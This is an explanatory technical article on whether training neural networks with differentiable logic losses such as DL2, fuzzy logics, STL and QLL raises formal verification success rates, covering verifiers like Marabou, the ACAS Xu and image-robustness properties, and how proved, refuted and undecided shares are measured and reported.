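# Whether training with differentiable logic losses raises formal verification success rates

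## Training a network toward a property and then proving it

Formal verification of a neural network means proving computationally that its output meets a stated condition for every input in some set. Testing cannot do this, because the set usually holds infinitely many inputs. Networks trained on data alone do badly on such proofs. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers in the ordinary way, then tried to prove that small changes to an image leave the output stable. The classifiers were accurate, but the proof succeeded for at most 1.5% of the images.

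One remedy is a differentiable logic, a rule that translates a logical formula into a number that gradient descent, the standard training method, can improve. A developer writes down the condition, turns it into a penalty (the logic loss), and trains the network on both that penalty and the data. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, runs only after this training. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, recommend this order because networks rarely satisfy such constraints by default. How much the training raises the share of successful proofs is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how both the training and the proof work.

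### Properties and input regions

A property has the form "for every x in the input region, a condition on f(x) holds", where f is the network and the input region is a set of inputs.

For an image classifier and an image x₀ with correct label y, the input region is every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a radius ε, and the condition is that y still gets the highest score. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, the region is a small box in 784 dimensions. This property is local because each image has its own box. "The classifier is robust" is therefore a separate property for each image, which is why results for image classifiers come as percentages.

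The other standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked prototype ACAS Xu networks that take five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and score five possible advisories, with the lowest score marking the best one. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score, which would make it the worst advisory, when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. This property is global because it covers a fixed box of the input space that doesn't depend on any data point.

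### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training minimises a prediction loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Training with a differentiable logic adds a second term. In the form that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, give it, with slightly different notation, the objective is

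$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,\,y)}\Big[\,L_{\text{pred}}(f_\theta(x_0),\,y)\;+\;\lambda \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(x_0)} L_{\text{logic}}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, the average runs over the training data, and B is the box of radius ε around x₀. The logic loss measures how badly f(x) violates the condition. If the condition is that one score be at least as high as another, a simple logic loss is the shortfall, or zero when there is none. The logics differ in such choices, above all in how they combine several conditions into one number.

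The weight λ, which balances the two terms, is easy to get wrong. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) report that the grid search over the weights in their earlier work had kept the logics from performing at their best. They replaced it with a method that adjusts the balance during training.

The maximum in the second term ties the objective to the whole region instead of to the data points. Computing it exactly at every training step is infeasible, so the program uses a search instead, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). At each training step, the program holds the weights fixed, computes how the logic loss changes with each pixel of x₀, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It sets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the box.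 After dozens of these moves, often from several random starting points, it keeps the input with the highest logic loss it has found, x*. If the condition fails at x*, then x* is a counterexample. The program then adds the prediction loss at the original image to λ times the logic loss at x* and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, before moving on to the next batch of images.

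In their 2024 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues took 20 to 40 steps from each of 3 to 70 random starting points, over 50 passes through the data. Even a search of that size evaluates the loss only at particular points. The proof depends on the true maximum loss over the box. The loss at x*, the point the search finds, cannot exceed that maximum and may be well below it if the step size is badly chosen, so training reduces only a lower bound on the maximum.

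### What the verifier does

A verifier receives a network with fixed weights, bounds on the inputs that define the input region, and the negation of the condition. It then searches the region for an input that satisfies the negation. For the collision-avoidance property, the negation is four linear inequalities, which together require "clear of conflict" to score at least as high as each of the other four advisories. For an image with ten possible labels, the negation requires some other label to score at least as high as y, and the verifier can check the nine other labels one at a time.

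Verification has three possible outcomes. If no input violates the property, the solver reports "unsatisfiable" and the property is proved. If the verifier finds such an input, the property is refuted and the input is a counterexample. If time runs out first, the case stays undecided. Katz and colleagues saw all three. A property that caps the "clear of conflict" score for distant, slow intruders held on 41 networks and timed out on 4. The never-worst property above held on one network and failed on 35. The failures later turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory. A refutation therefore shows that a network violates the property as written, which may not be quite the property its writers needed.

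Proving a property of a network is hard mainly because of its activation functions. Most networks in this field use ReLUs, units that pass a positive input through unchanged and output zero otherwise. Suppose a toy network has a single input x and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs their sum. This sum is the absolute value of x, so the output stays at or below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. The method of proving this that needs the least computation is to pass ranges through the network layer by layer. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. This range is correct but too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never positive together. Splitting the proof into cases fixes the problem. When x ≥ 0, the second unit is zero and the output is x. When x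 < 0, the first unit is zero and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

Passing ranges through the network is an incomplete verification method because it may fail to prove a true property, although any proof it finds is valid. A complete verifier splits the problem into cases and, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample. The splitting is slow. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, standard methods quickly solve the linear problem that remains, but n ReLUs allow 2ⁿ combinations, and in the worst case a solver has to go through all of them (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, or about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

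No method can avoid this blow-up in general unless it also solves a large class of other hard problems. Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. In their construction, inputs near 0 and 1 stand for false and true, a ReLU for each clause checks that at least one of its parts is true, and a last node adds up the clauses. The sum can reach its maximum only if the original problem has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would be fast on 3-SAT too. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But with a bounded number of ReLUs it can be solved in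 polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the size of the input.

Verification usually needs fewer splits than the worst case. A ReLU may need a split only if it is unstable, meaning its input can be either negative or positive within the region, and each split narrows the bounds on the other ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the rest was active or inactive.

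Marabou, the successor to their tool, is the verifier in several of the main experiments on differentiable logics, including those of Casadio and both Flinkow papers. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure. Marabou first narrows the bounds on every variable, which turns some ReLUs into linear equations. It then replaces each remaining ReLU with a looser, convex constraint and looks for values that reduce the total violation of the true ReLU equations to zero. If it finds them, it has a counterexample. If even the loosened constraints have no solution, no counterexample exists in that case. Otherwise, it splits the problem into two cases on the ReLU that has the largest effect on the total violation, tightens the bounds again, and treats each case in the same way. The property is proved when every case has been ruled out. The full procedure is complete for ReLU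 networks, but bound-tightening alone would not be.

Rounding error leaves a small doubt about whether a property reported as proved actually holds. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that it does not guarantee correct verdicts. Marabou can produce a certificate for a separate program to check, though Wu and colleagues say this works with only some of its features.

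A proof applies to one set of weights. If the verifier refutes the property or times out, the developer can retrain with the property in the loss, but must then verify the new weights from the start. Casadio and colleagues call this loop the continuous verification cycle. As in this cycle, the experiments in the 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues use the same formula for training and proof.

### Truer, or only easier to prove

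Suppose training with a logic loss raises the share of images for which a verifier can prove the property from 20% to 60%. The property may now hold for more images, or it may have already held for many of them before, and training made the proofs fast enough to finish within the verifier's time limit.

The toy network satisfies the property but is harder to verify than a second network that computes ½·ReLU(x + 1). For inputs between −1 and 1, the second network's output also never exceeds 1, so the property is true of both. But the input to its only hidden unit runs from 0 to 2. Because that input is never negative, there are no cases to split, and passing ranges through the network once proves the property.

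Proof times vary greatly in real networks. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that the advisory stays the same within a radius of 0.01 around a certain point. Proving the same for a radius of 0.1 around that point took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. Under the limit of 30 seconds per case that both Flinkow papers set, the second property would have counted as undecided even though it is true.

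The proved share alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two effects, but the refuted and undecided shares help. One constraint in the 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues requires that, for an image of clothing, the correct label outscore every kind of footwear, and that for an image of footwear it outscore every kind of clothing. With plain training, the verifier Marabou proved this for 19.0% of the test images and left 1.8% undecided, finding neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it refuted about 79%. After training with DL2, an early differentiable logic, it proved 31.0%, left 36.6% undecided and refuted about 32%. The refuted share thus fell by 47 points, while the proved share rose by 12 and the undecided share by about 35. Some of the undecided cases are presumably true but hard to prove, and others may have a counterexample that Marabou could not find in 30 seconds. The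 figures are averages over five runs with a wide spread (the standard deviation of DL2's proved share is 19 points), so the exact split deserves little weight.

### What to compare it with

The usual baseline is a network trained on the data alone. This comparison favors logic losses, because a network trained with one gets both the penalty and the difficult inputs that PGD found. Flinkow and colleagues state that their 2026 baseline had neither. Some of the gain over such a baseline could come from the difficult inputs, regardless of which logic produced the penalty.

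Ordinary adversarial training uses the same kind of search as training with a logic loss, but it searches for the inputs with the highest prediction loss and trains the network on those. Comparing the two methods therefore helps separate the effect of the logic loss from the effect of the search. For image robustness, adversarial training is a close alternative, because a low enough prediction loss everywhere in the input box guarantees the correct label there. It is less suited to the collision-avoidance property, which rules out one ranking of the advisories without specifying a correct one. Any advantage specific to the logic loss should be easier to see on that property.

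Certified training is probably the most demanding comparison. It also aims for a low worst-case loss, but instead of searching for the worst input, it computes an upper bound on the loss over the entire box, for instance by passing ranges through the network as in the toy example, and trains the weights to lower that bound. PGD can underestimate the worst-case loss, but the bound is never below it, so a bound low enough to exclude any violation is already a proof. Flinkow and colleagues (2024) name certified training as their next step because training against PGD gives no formal guarantee.

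## How each logic turns a property into a loss

A differentiable logic first turns each comparison between two numbers in a property into a value that measures how well the comparison holds. It then combines these values using separate formulas for "and", "or" and "implies". The logics differ in these formulas and in the range of values they allow.

For example, a classifier might give the true class a raw score (a logit, before conversion to a probability) of 2.0 and two rival classes scores of 1.5 and 2.4. The property that the true class scores at least as high as both rivals requires both 1.5 ≤ 2.0 and 2.4 ≤ 2.0. The first comparison holds by 0.5, and the second fails by 0.4.

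### DL2

DL2 gives each formula a value of 0 or more, where 0 means true, and uses that value as the loss. The comparison x ≤ y becomes max(x − y, 0), the amount by which it fails. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. In the example, the two comparisons get 0 and 0.4, so the loss is 0.4. If the true class had to beat only one of the rivals, the loss would be 0 × 0.4 = 0, and the property would hold.

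The gradient determines what training changes. Here the loss falls one for one as the true-class score rises or the 2.4 score falls, and the 1.5 score has no effect. For an "or", the slope for each part equals the loss of the other part. If the losses are 0.1 and 2, the part with loss 0.1 has slope 2 and the part with loss 2 has slope 0.1. Training therefore works mainly on the part that is already close to holding, which is sensible because an "or" needs only one part to hold.

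Because DL2 has no formula for "not", it rewrites the comparison, so "not (x ≤ y)" becomes y < x. It treats "A implies B" as "not A, or B".

### The fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics, which are much older than deep learning, give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 minus that degree. They usually have no comparisons, so researchers have had to add some. In their 2024 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues used

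$$[x \le y] \;=\; 1-\frac{\max(x-y,\;0)}{|x|+|y|}$$

This measures a violation relative to the size of the numbers compared, so 21 ≤ 20 is as wrong as 21,000 ≤ 20,000, whereas DL2 gives the second a loss a thousand times larger. The two comparisons in the example get 1 and 1 − 0.4/4.4, or about 0.909.

The formula suits probabilities better than raw scores. If a rival class's score is positive and the true class's score is negative, the fraction equals 1 whatever their sizes, so the loss is at its maximum and has no gradient to reduce it. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the older logics in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. They found errors in how earlier work, some of it their own, had scaled comparisons of this kind to fit between 0 and 1.

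The table gives the connectives of all the logics, with a and b as the values of A and B.

| Logic | Range | A and B | A or B | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 (true) to ∞ | a + b | a · b | as "not A, or B" |
| Gödel | 0 to 1 (true) | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 (true) | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |
| Product | 0 to 1 (true) | a · b | a + b − a · b | Reichenbach: 1 − a + a · b. Goguen: 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |
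| Yager (r ≥ 1) | 0 to 1 (true) | max(1 − ((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((a^r + b^r)^(1/r), 1) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise 1 − ((1 − b)^r − (1 − a)^r)^(1/r) |
| STL | −∞ to ∞, positive is true | weighted average (below) | −and(−a, −b) | none originally; b − a in the 2026 experiments |
| QLL | −∞ to ∞, 0 or less is true | (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) | b − a |

All four fuzzy "ands" compute the loss from the shortfalls of their parts, meaning the amounts by which the parts fall short of 1. Gödel's loss is the largest shortfall, and Łukasiewicz's is the sum of the shortfalls, capped at 1. Yager's loss with r = 2 is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls, also capped at 1. The product logic's loss is close to the sum when the shortfalls are small. Only one comparison falls short in the example, so all four logics give the same loss, 0.091.

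The loss needs a formula for "implies" only when both halves of the implication concern the outputs, as in "if the score for cat is high, then dog outscores frog". In the robustness and collision-avoidance properties, the "if" part describes the inputs, and the search satisfies it by staying inside the box.

Suppose A is true to degree a = 0.8 and B to degree b = 0.6. The implication A → B is then true to degree 0.6 in Gödel's logic, 0.8 in Łukasiewicz's, 0.68 with Reichenbach's formula, 0.75 with Goguen's and 0.65 in Yager's with r = 2. (The 2024 experiments used a different formula for Yager, b^a, which gives 0.66.) The gradients differ more. Reichenbach's value rises with slope 0.8 as B becomes truer and rises with slope 0.4 as A becomes less true, so training can partly satisfy the implication by making A false (vacuous satisfaction). Gödel's value here doesn't depend on A.

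Fuzzy negation can distort a property too. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "not (5 ≤ 3)", which is true but gets a degree of truth of only 0.25, because 5 ≤ 3 itself gets 0.75.

### The signal temporal logic measure

*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) presents a measure designed for machines that learn tasks by trial and error. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses conditions over time, such as staying out of one area until reaching another. The older measure scored an "and" by its worst part, so a learner got no reward for improving any other part. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. Network properties need only their "and" and a plain comparison.

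The values cover the whole number line, and positive means true. The comparison x ≤ y becomes y − x, so the two comparisons in the example get 0.5 and −0.4. The loss is the final value with its sign reversed. For values a₁ to aₙ with minimum m, let gᵢ be the gap between aᵢ and the minimum, relative to the minimum's size. The gaps determine weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and the "and" is

$$
\mathrm{and}(a_1,\dots,a_n)=
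\begin{cases}
m\,\sum_i w_i\,e^{-g_i} & \text{if } m<0\\[1ex]
0 & \text{if } m=0\\[1ex]
\sum_i w_i\,a_i & \text{if } m>0
\end{cases}
\qquad
g_i=\frac{a_i-m}{|m|},\quad w_i=\frac{e^{-\nu g_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\nu g_j}}
$$

The lowest value gets the largest weight, and as the constant ν grows, the result approaches the plain minimum. When the minimum is positive, the "and" is the weighted average of the values aᵢ. When it is negative, the average uses m·exp(−gᵢ) in place of each aᵢ. This number is always negative, so one failed part makes the whole "and" negative. With ν = 5, the example gives −0.400, a loss of 0.400.

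Averaging can lower the STL loss even when the true class scores below more rivals. If the first rival's score rises from 1.5 to 2.2, the true class scores below both rivals instead of one, yet the loss falls from 0.400 to 0.388. The new failure is milder than the existing one, so it pulls the average toward zero.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) is the newest of these logics. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) developed its theory, and Flinkow and colleagues tested it the same year. QLL also uses the whole number line, but low values mean true, so the value is itself the loss. The comparison x ≤ y becomes x − y, which gives −0.5 and 0.4 in the example. QLL has two kinds of "and". One is addition, for independent statements, and the other, which the experiments use, is a smooth maximum known as log-sum-exp.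 With its "hardness" constant p set to 5, the example's loss is 0.402.

This soft "and" is never below the true maximum, and the most it can exceed it by is log(n)/p, where n is the number of parts. To see why, let dᵢ be the values of the parts. The sum of the n terms exp(p·dᵢ) is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

$$\max_i d_i\;\le\;\frac{1}{p}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{p\,d_i}\;\le\;\max_i d_i+\frac{\log n}{p}$$

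If the QLL loss is zero or less, then the maximum is too, and every comparison holds. But the loss can stay above zero when every comparison holds narrowly. To guarantee a loss of zero or less, the true class must lead each of its n rivals by a margin of at least log(n)/p, which is larger when p is lower. With nine rivals, the margin is 2.2 when p = 1, 0.44 when p = 5 and 0.22 when p = 10.

The soft "or" errs in the opposite direction. It lies below the true minimum by up to log(n)/p, so it can count a false statement as true. If two alternatives each fail by 0.1 and p = 5, the loss is −0.039, even though neither alternative holds. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a loss of zero or less is equivalent to the property only in the limit as p goes to infinity.

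On ordinary classification, the QLL loss turns out to be something familiar. As Flinkow and colleagues write the property, the list of comparisons includes the true class against itself, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. With y_c as the true-class score and yᵢ as the scores of all classes, the loss at p = 1 is then

$$\log\sum_i e^{\,y_i-y_c}\;=\;-\log\frac{e^{\,y_c}}{\sum_i e^{\,y_i}}$$

The right-hand side is cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss for classifiers. For this property, training with QLL at p = 1 therefore adds ordinary adversarial training to the prediction loss. For other values of p, the loss is 1/p times the cross-entropy computed on scores multiplied by p.

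### When the true class barely wins

If the second rival's score drops from 2.4 to 1.99, the true class wins by 0.01 and the property holds. The table compares this case with the original one and with the case in which both rivals are ahead of the true class. The slopes are the rates at which the loss rises with the first and second rivals' scores.

| Logic | Rivals 1.5 and 2.4: loss | Slopes | Rivals 2.2 and 2.4: loss | Rivals 1.5 and 1.99: loss | Slopes |
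|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.400 | 0 and 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gödel | 0.091 | 0 and 0.21 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.091 | 0 and 0.21 | 0.139 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Product | 0.091 | 0 and 0.21 | 0.134 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Yager (r = 2) | 0.091 | 0 and 0.21 | 0.103 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| STL (ν = 5) | 0.400 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.388 | −0.010 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| QLL (p = 5) | 0.402 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.463 | 0.007 | 0.08 and 0.92 |

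Both Flinkow papers rescale the logic loss during training, which makes the fuzzy logics' smaller slopes matter less. Zero slopes are more serious, because rescaling leaves them at zero. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the loss is flat once the property holds, whether the true class leads by 0.01 or by 10. STL and QLL have a signed scale, so the loss keeps falling as the lead widens.

A flat loss has two effects. First, training builds no safety margin, because the loss gives no gradient once the property holds at the input the search has found, even though a worse input may be nearby. A margin could also help the verifier, because quickly computed bounds overestimate the output. For instance, passing ranges through the earlier toy network would immediately prove "at most 2" but not "at most 1.5".

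Second, a flat loss gives PGD no direction to move in at an image where the true class already leads. The search gets going only if a random start lands on a violation or close enough for a step to reach one. The same flatness can also weaken the attack used to evaluate the trained network.

DL2's designers proved that its loss is 0 if and only if the property holds. Capucci and colleagues make the related criticism that this is of little use, because in practice the loss is never exactly 0. Their criticism is fair for a loss averaged over many images. At a single input, though, the DL2 loss is often exactly 0, as it is here, and a loss of 0 doesn't show how close the property is to failing.

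However, a network can increase the margin between its scores without tolerating larger changes to its input. Multiplying all of its outputs by ten turns a margin of 0.01 into 0.1, but the same changes to the image still flip the answer. A signed loss rewards this rescaling as much as it rewards real robustness.

### Whether the gradient reaches every part

Varnai and Dimarogonas defined a property called "shadow-lifting" to prevent shadowing. An "and" has this property if, whenever all its parts have the same nonzero value, improving any one of them improves the whole. Formally, the partial derivative with respect to each part must be positive at such points. If the "and" is smooth there, doesn't depend on the order of its parts, and returns v when every part equals v, each derivative is 1/n, where n is the number of parts.

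Gödel's "and" is not shadow-lifting because it takes the minimum, and raising one of two equal values leaves the minimum unchanged. Łukasiewicz's and Yager's are not shadow-lifting either, because they are flat wherever the parts are far from true. For instance, Łukasiewicz's "and" of 0.4 and 0.4 is 0, and small increases in those values leave it at 0. The product is shadow-lifting, but only weakly. Its slope for one part equals the value of the other, so two parts at 0.1 each get a slope of only 0.1, even though both are far from true.

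DL2's sum passes, with a slope of 1 everywhere, but its comparisons cut off the signal before it reaches the "and", which is why the 1.5 rival gets no gradient in the table. STL also passes, though Affeldt and colleagues found the original proof incomplete and had to supply the missing cases. However, the definition covers only points where all parts are equal, and the fall from 0.400 to 0.388 shows that STL's "and" can respond in the wrong direction at other points. QLL meets a stronger condition: the derivative for every part is positive at all finite values and is largest for the most violated part.

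Too much shadow-lifting can hurt learning. Varnai and Dimarogonas warn that if an "and" rewards every partial improvement too much, the learner can get stuck in a local optimum where it does well on the easy parts but never satisfies the hard one.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once, though all three properties are desirable. An "and" is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative if the grouping of the parts makes no difference.

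A differentiable "and" that treats its parts alike cannot be both idempotent and associative. If two parts both equal v, idempotence means that raising both by a tiny ε raises the result by ε, so raising only one raises it by ε/2. Associativity makes and(v, and(v, x)) equal to and(and(v, v), x), which idempotence reduces to and(v, x). But when x is v + ε, the first expression equals v + ε/4 and the last equals v + ε/2, which is a contradiction.

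Ślusarz and colleagues report that the original proof of this result fails in their more general framework, where they treat the result as a conjecture. The 2024 paper by Flinkow and colleagues states the result without the idempotence condition, but that version is false because DL2's addition is both associative and shadow-lifting.

Each logic lacks at least one desirable property. Gödel's lacks shadow-lifting, and Łukasiewicz's and Yager's lack both shadow-lifting and idempotence. STL lacks associativity, so it needs a single formula for the whole list of parts. DL2, the product logic and QLL lack idempotence. Stating a failed condition twice doubles its loss in DL2 and adds log(2)/p to the loss in QLL.

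Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that an "and" cannot be smooth everywhere, idempotent and exact in its sign, where exact means that its value is nonnegative if and only if every part's value is nonnegative. If one part is 0 and the other is positive, a continuous and exact "and" must equal 0. Starting with both parts at 0, raising either one alone therefore changes nothing. A smooth function would then barely change when both rise slightly together, but idempotence requires it to rise by the same amount as the parts. STL keeps the exact sign but has some kinks. QLL is smooth, but at finite p it crosses zero in slightly the wrong place.

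### Which features go with more proofs

The best evidence concerns the flat region. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a property with a single comparison, that the true-class score stays above a threshold. Without "and" or "or", STL and QLL have the same signed loss, and DL2 differs only in cutting it off at zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the verifier proved the property for 93.4% of the test images when networks were trained with the signed loss and 24.2% when they were trained with DL2. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the signed loss did better because it avoids zero gradients and because its range matches that of cross-entropy. The second reason seems weaker, because cross-entropy is never negative and a signed loss can be. The property is also easy to satisfy, because a network can clear the threshold by adding the same constant to every score, which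 doesn't change the cross-entropy.

Shadow-lifting has weaker support. In the 2024 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on a property that joined several conditions with "and" and "or", and measured how often the property held under attack. Łukasiewicz's logic scored highest, at 94.2%. The product logic, the only fuzzy one with a shadow-lifting "and", reached 92.8%, and DL2 reached 88.6%. They concluded that strong gradients matter more than shadow-lifting or faithfulness to classical logic.

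The 2026 paper presents its results as confirming the value of shadow-lifting, because the fuzzy logics did worse than the others. But the product logic did no better than the other fuzzy logics, and STL had no proved cases on classification robustness either. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of range may explain the pattern. They also call their results inconclusive on whether it helps for "and" and "or" to approach the maximum and minimum.

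The benefit of QLL's built-in margin is also a conjecture. On the clothing and footwear property, the proved share was 97.4% at p = 1 and between 87% and 90% at p = 2, 5 and 10, which is consistent with a larger margin helping. The standard deviations at the higher values of p are around 12 points, so the trend may be noise.

QLL's advantage over the other logics on classification robustness may have a simpler explanation. Its loss for this property is a rescaled cross-entropy, so the advantage may be that of adversarial training. The 2026 experiments include no adversarially trained network for comparison, so they cannot confirm or rule this out.

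## How verification success is measured and reported

A satisfaction rate of 70% can mean that an attack found no counterexample for 70% of the images, that a verifier proved the property for 70% of them, or that it proved the property for 70% of the images on which it finished in time.

### Three measures of satisfaction

Casadio and colleagues defined the three measures that both Flinkow papers use. In the formulas, X is a set of data points, B(x₀) is again the box around x₀, and P(x) is the condition that the output must meet at input x. The symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

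Satisfaction on random samples (constraint accuracy, CAcc) is the share of randomly drawn inputs that meet the condition. With k random inputs x₁ to x_k from each box, it is

$$\mathrm{CAcc}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x_0\in X}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[P(x_j)]$$

Attack-based satisfaction (constraint security, CSec) replaces the random inputs with A(x₀), the worst input that an attack such as PGD finds in the box:

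$$\mathrm{CSec}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x_0\in X}\mathbf{1}[P(A(x_0))]$$

Constraint satisfaction (CSat) covers every input in the box:

$$\mathrm{CSat}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x_0\in X}\mathbf{1}[\,P(x)\text{ for all }x\in B(x_0)\,]$$

The last formula gives the true share of cases in which the property holds. A verifier with a time limit gives only the share it proves, the verified satisfaction, which may be lower. Papers call both CSat.

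The names can also mislead across papers, because DL2's designers used "constraint accuracy" for the attack-based measure.

Random sampling is a weak test because violations usually fill only a tiny part of a box with hundreds of dimensions. Casadio and colleagues measured 100% and over 98% on two robustness properties this way, called the performance deceptively high, and left the measure out of their detailed results.

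### How the measures are ordered

If a verifier proves the property for a data point, no input in the box violates it. The attack can only return an input from that box, so the case also counts toward attack-based satisfaction. On the same network, property, radius and data points, it follows that

$$\text{verified satisfaction}\;\le\;\text{true share}\;\le\;\text{attack-based satisfaction}$$

The true share can't exceed satisfaction on random samples either, for the same reason. But either the random or the attack-based measure can be the higher of the two. Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with Gödel's logic on a property about which kinds of object resemble each other. The attack found no counterexample for 86.1% of the images, but only 65.1% passed a test with one random input each. A violation found at random is still a counterexample, so the property held for at most 65.1%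 of the images, and the attack missed a violation on at least 21%.

Published tables can seem to break the order between proofs and attacks. The usual reason is that proofs are slow, so researchers attack the whole test set but verify only a small random part of it, as Flinkow and colleagues did in 2026. Suppose that 96% of 10,000 images survive an attack and that a verifier could prove the property for 95% of them. If the researchers verify 200 random images, the standard error of the proved share is

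$$\sqrt{0.95\times 0.05/200}\approx 1.5\text{ percentage points}$$

A result of 97% proved would then be unremarkable, even though it is higher than the share that survived the attack.

Attack-based and verified satisfaction may also be measured at different radii. In one row of the 2026 results, a baseline has 19.3% attack-based satisfaction and 66.6% verified satisfaction, but the attack used a radius of 0.1 and the proof a radius of 0.05. The two may also be measured on different networks. Casadio and colleagues attacked networks with 100 hidden units but verified networks with 30, because the larger networks were harder to verify.

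### Counting undecided cases

Suppose a verifier tries 200 cases for network A. It proves the property in 60, refutes it in 80 and leaves 60 undecided. The proved share is 60/200 = 30% of all cases, or 60/140 = 43% of the decided cases. The property holds in 30% of all cases if it fails in every undecided case, and in 120/200 = 60% if it holds in all of them. Network B, in the table below, has no undecided cases.

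| Network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Proved, of all cases | Proved, of decided cases | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 60 | 30% | 43% | 30% to 60% |
| B | 80 | 120 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

B has the higher success rate over all cases, while A has the higher rate over decided cases. The first measure counts time-outs as failures, which favors networks that are easy to verify, while the second excludes time-outs, which favors networks that are hard to verify. At the extreme, a verifier that proves one case out of 200 and times out on the rest has proved 100% of the decided cases.

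The share of decided cases in which the property holds would be a good estimate of the true share if the property held equally often among decided and undecided cases, but there is little reason to expect this. A single counterexample is enough to refute a property, while a proof has to cover the whole box, so cases where the property holds may well time out more often.

Raising the time limit can lower the percentage of decided cases that are proved, even when the verifier proves more cases. Suppose that doubling the limit for network A settles 20 more cases, with 5 proofs and 15 counterexamples. Proofs then fall from 43% to 41% of decided cases, but rise from 30% to 32.5% of all cases. The percentage of all cases that are proved can only stay the same or rise as the limit grows.

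An attack can narrow the range of possible values for the true share. If PGD finds counterexamples for 20 of network A's 60 undecided cases, the true share is at most 50%. If it finds them for 50 of the undecided cases and all 80 refuted ones, attack-based satisfaction is 35%. This is below the 43% verified among decided cases, so excluding undecided cases can reverse the usual order and make the verified rate higher than the attack-based rate, even when both are measured on the same cases.

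The two Flinkow papers calculate success rates over different totals. The 2024 paper gives shares of decided cases, with the counts beside them. It reports 55.3% for the DL2 network at radius 0.3, or 183 of 331 decided images. That is 36.6% of all 500 images, though the true share could be as high as 70.4% if the property holds for every undecided image. The 2026 paper gives shares of all cases and lists the undecided share in its own column, which is clearer. The 2024 percentages need to be recalculated over all cases before they can be compared with those from 2026.

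Some results leave out undecided cases. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) verified neural controllers for a small drone modelled on a gliding seed. They left a table cell empty when the verifier timed out before handling 100 data points. An empty cell therefore doesn't mean a result of zero, or necessarily a worse result than zero.

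### Other choices that change the result

The verification success rate depends on the radius at which it is measured. A smaller radius makes a property more likely to be true, and also easier to prove because fewer ReLUs are unstable in a smaller box. In 2024, Flinkow and colleagues trained at radius 0.4 and verified at five radii from 0.1 to 0.4. For the DL2 network, the verifier proved the property for 99.0% of all 500 images at the smallest radius and 14.6% at the largest.

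Studies also differ in which data points they verify. Casadio and colleagues wrote their formulas for the training set but verified 200 test images, while Kessler and colleagues verified local robustness around training points. Because training lowers the logic loss around the training points, the proved share may be higher there than on new data.

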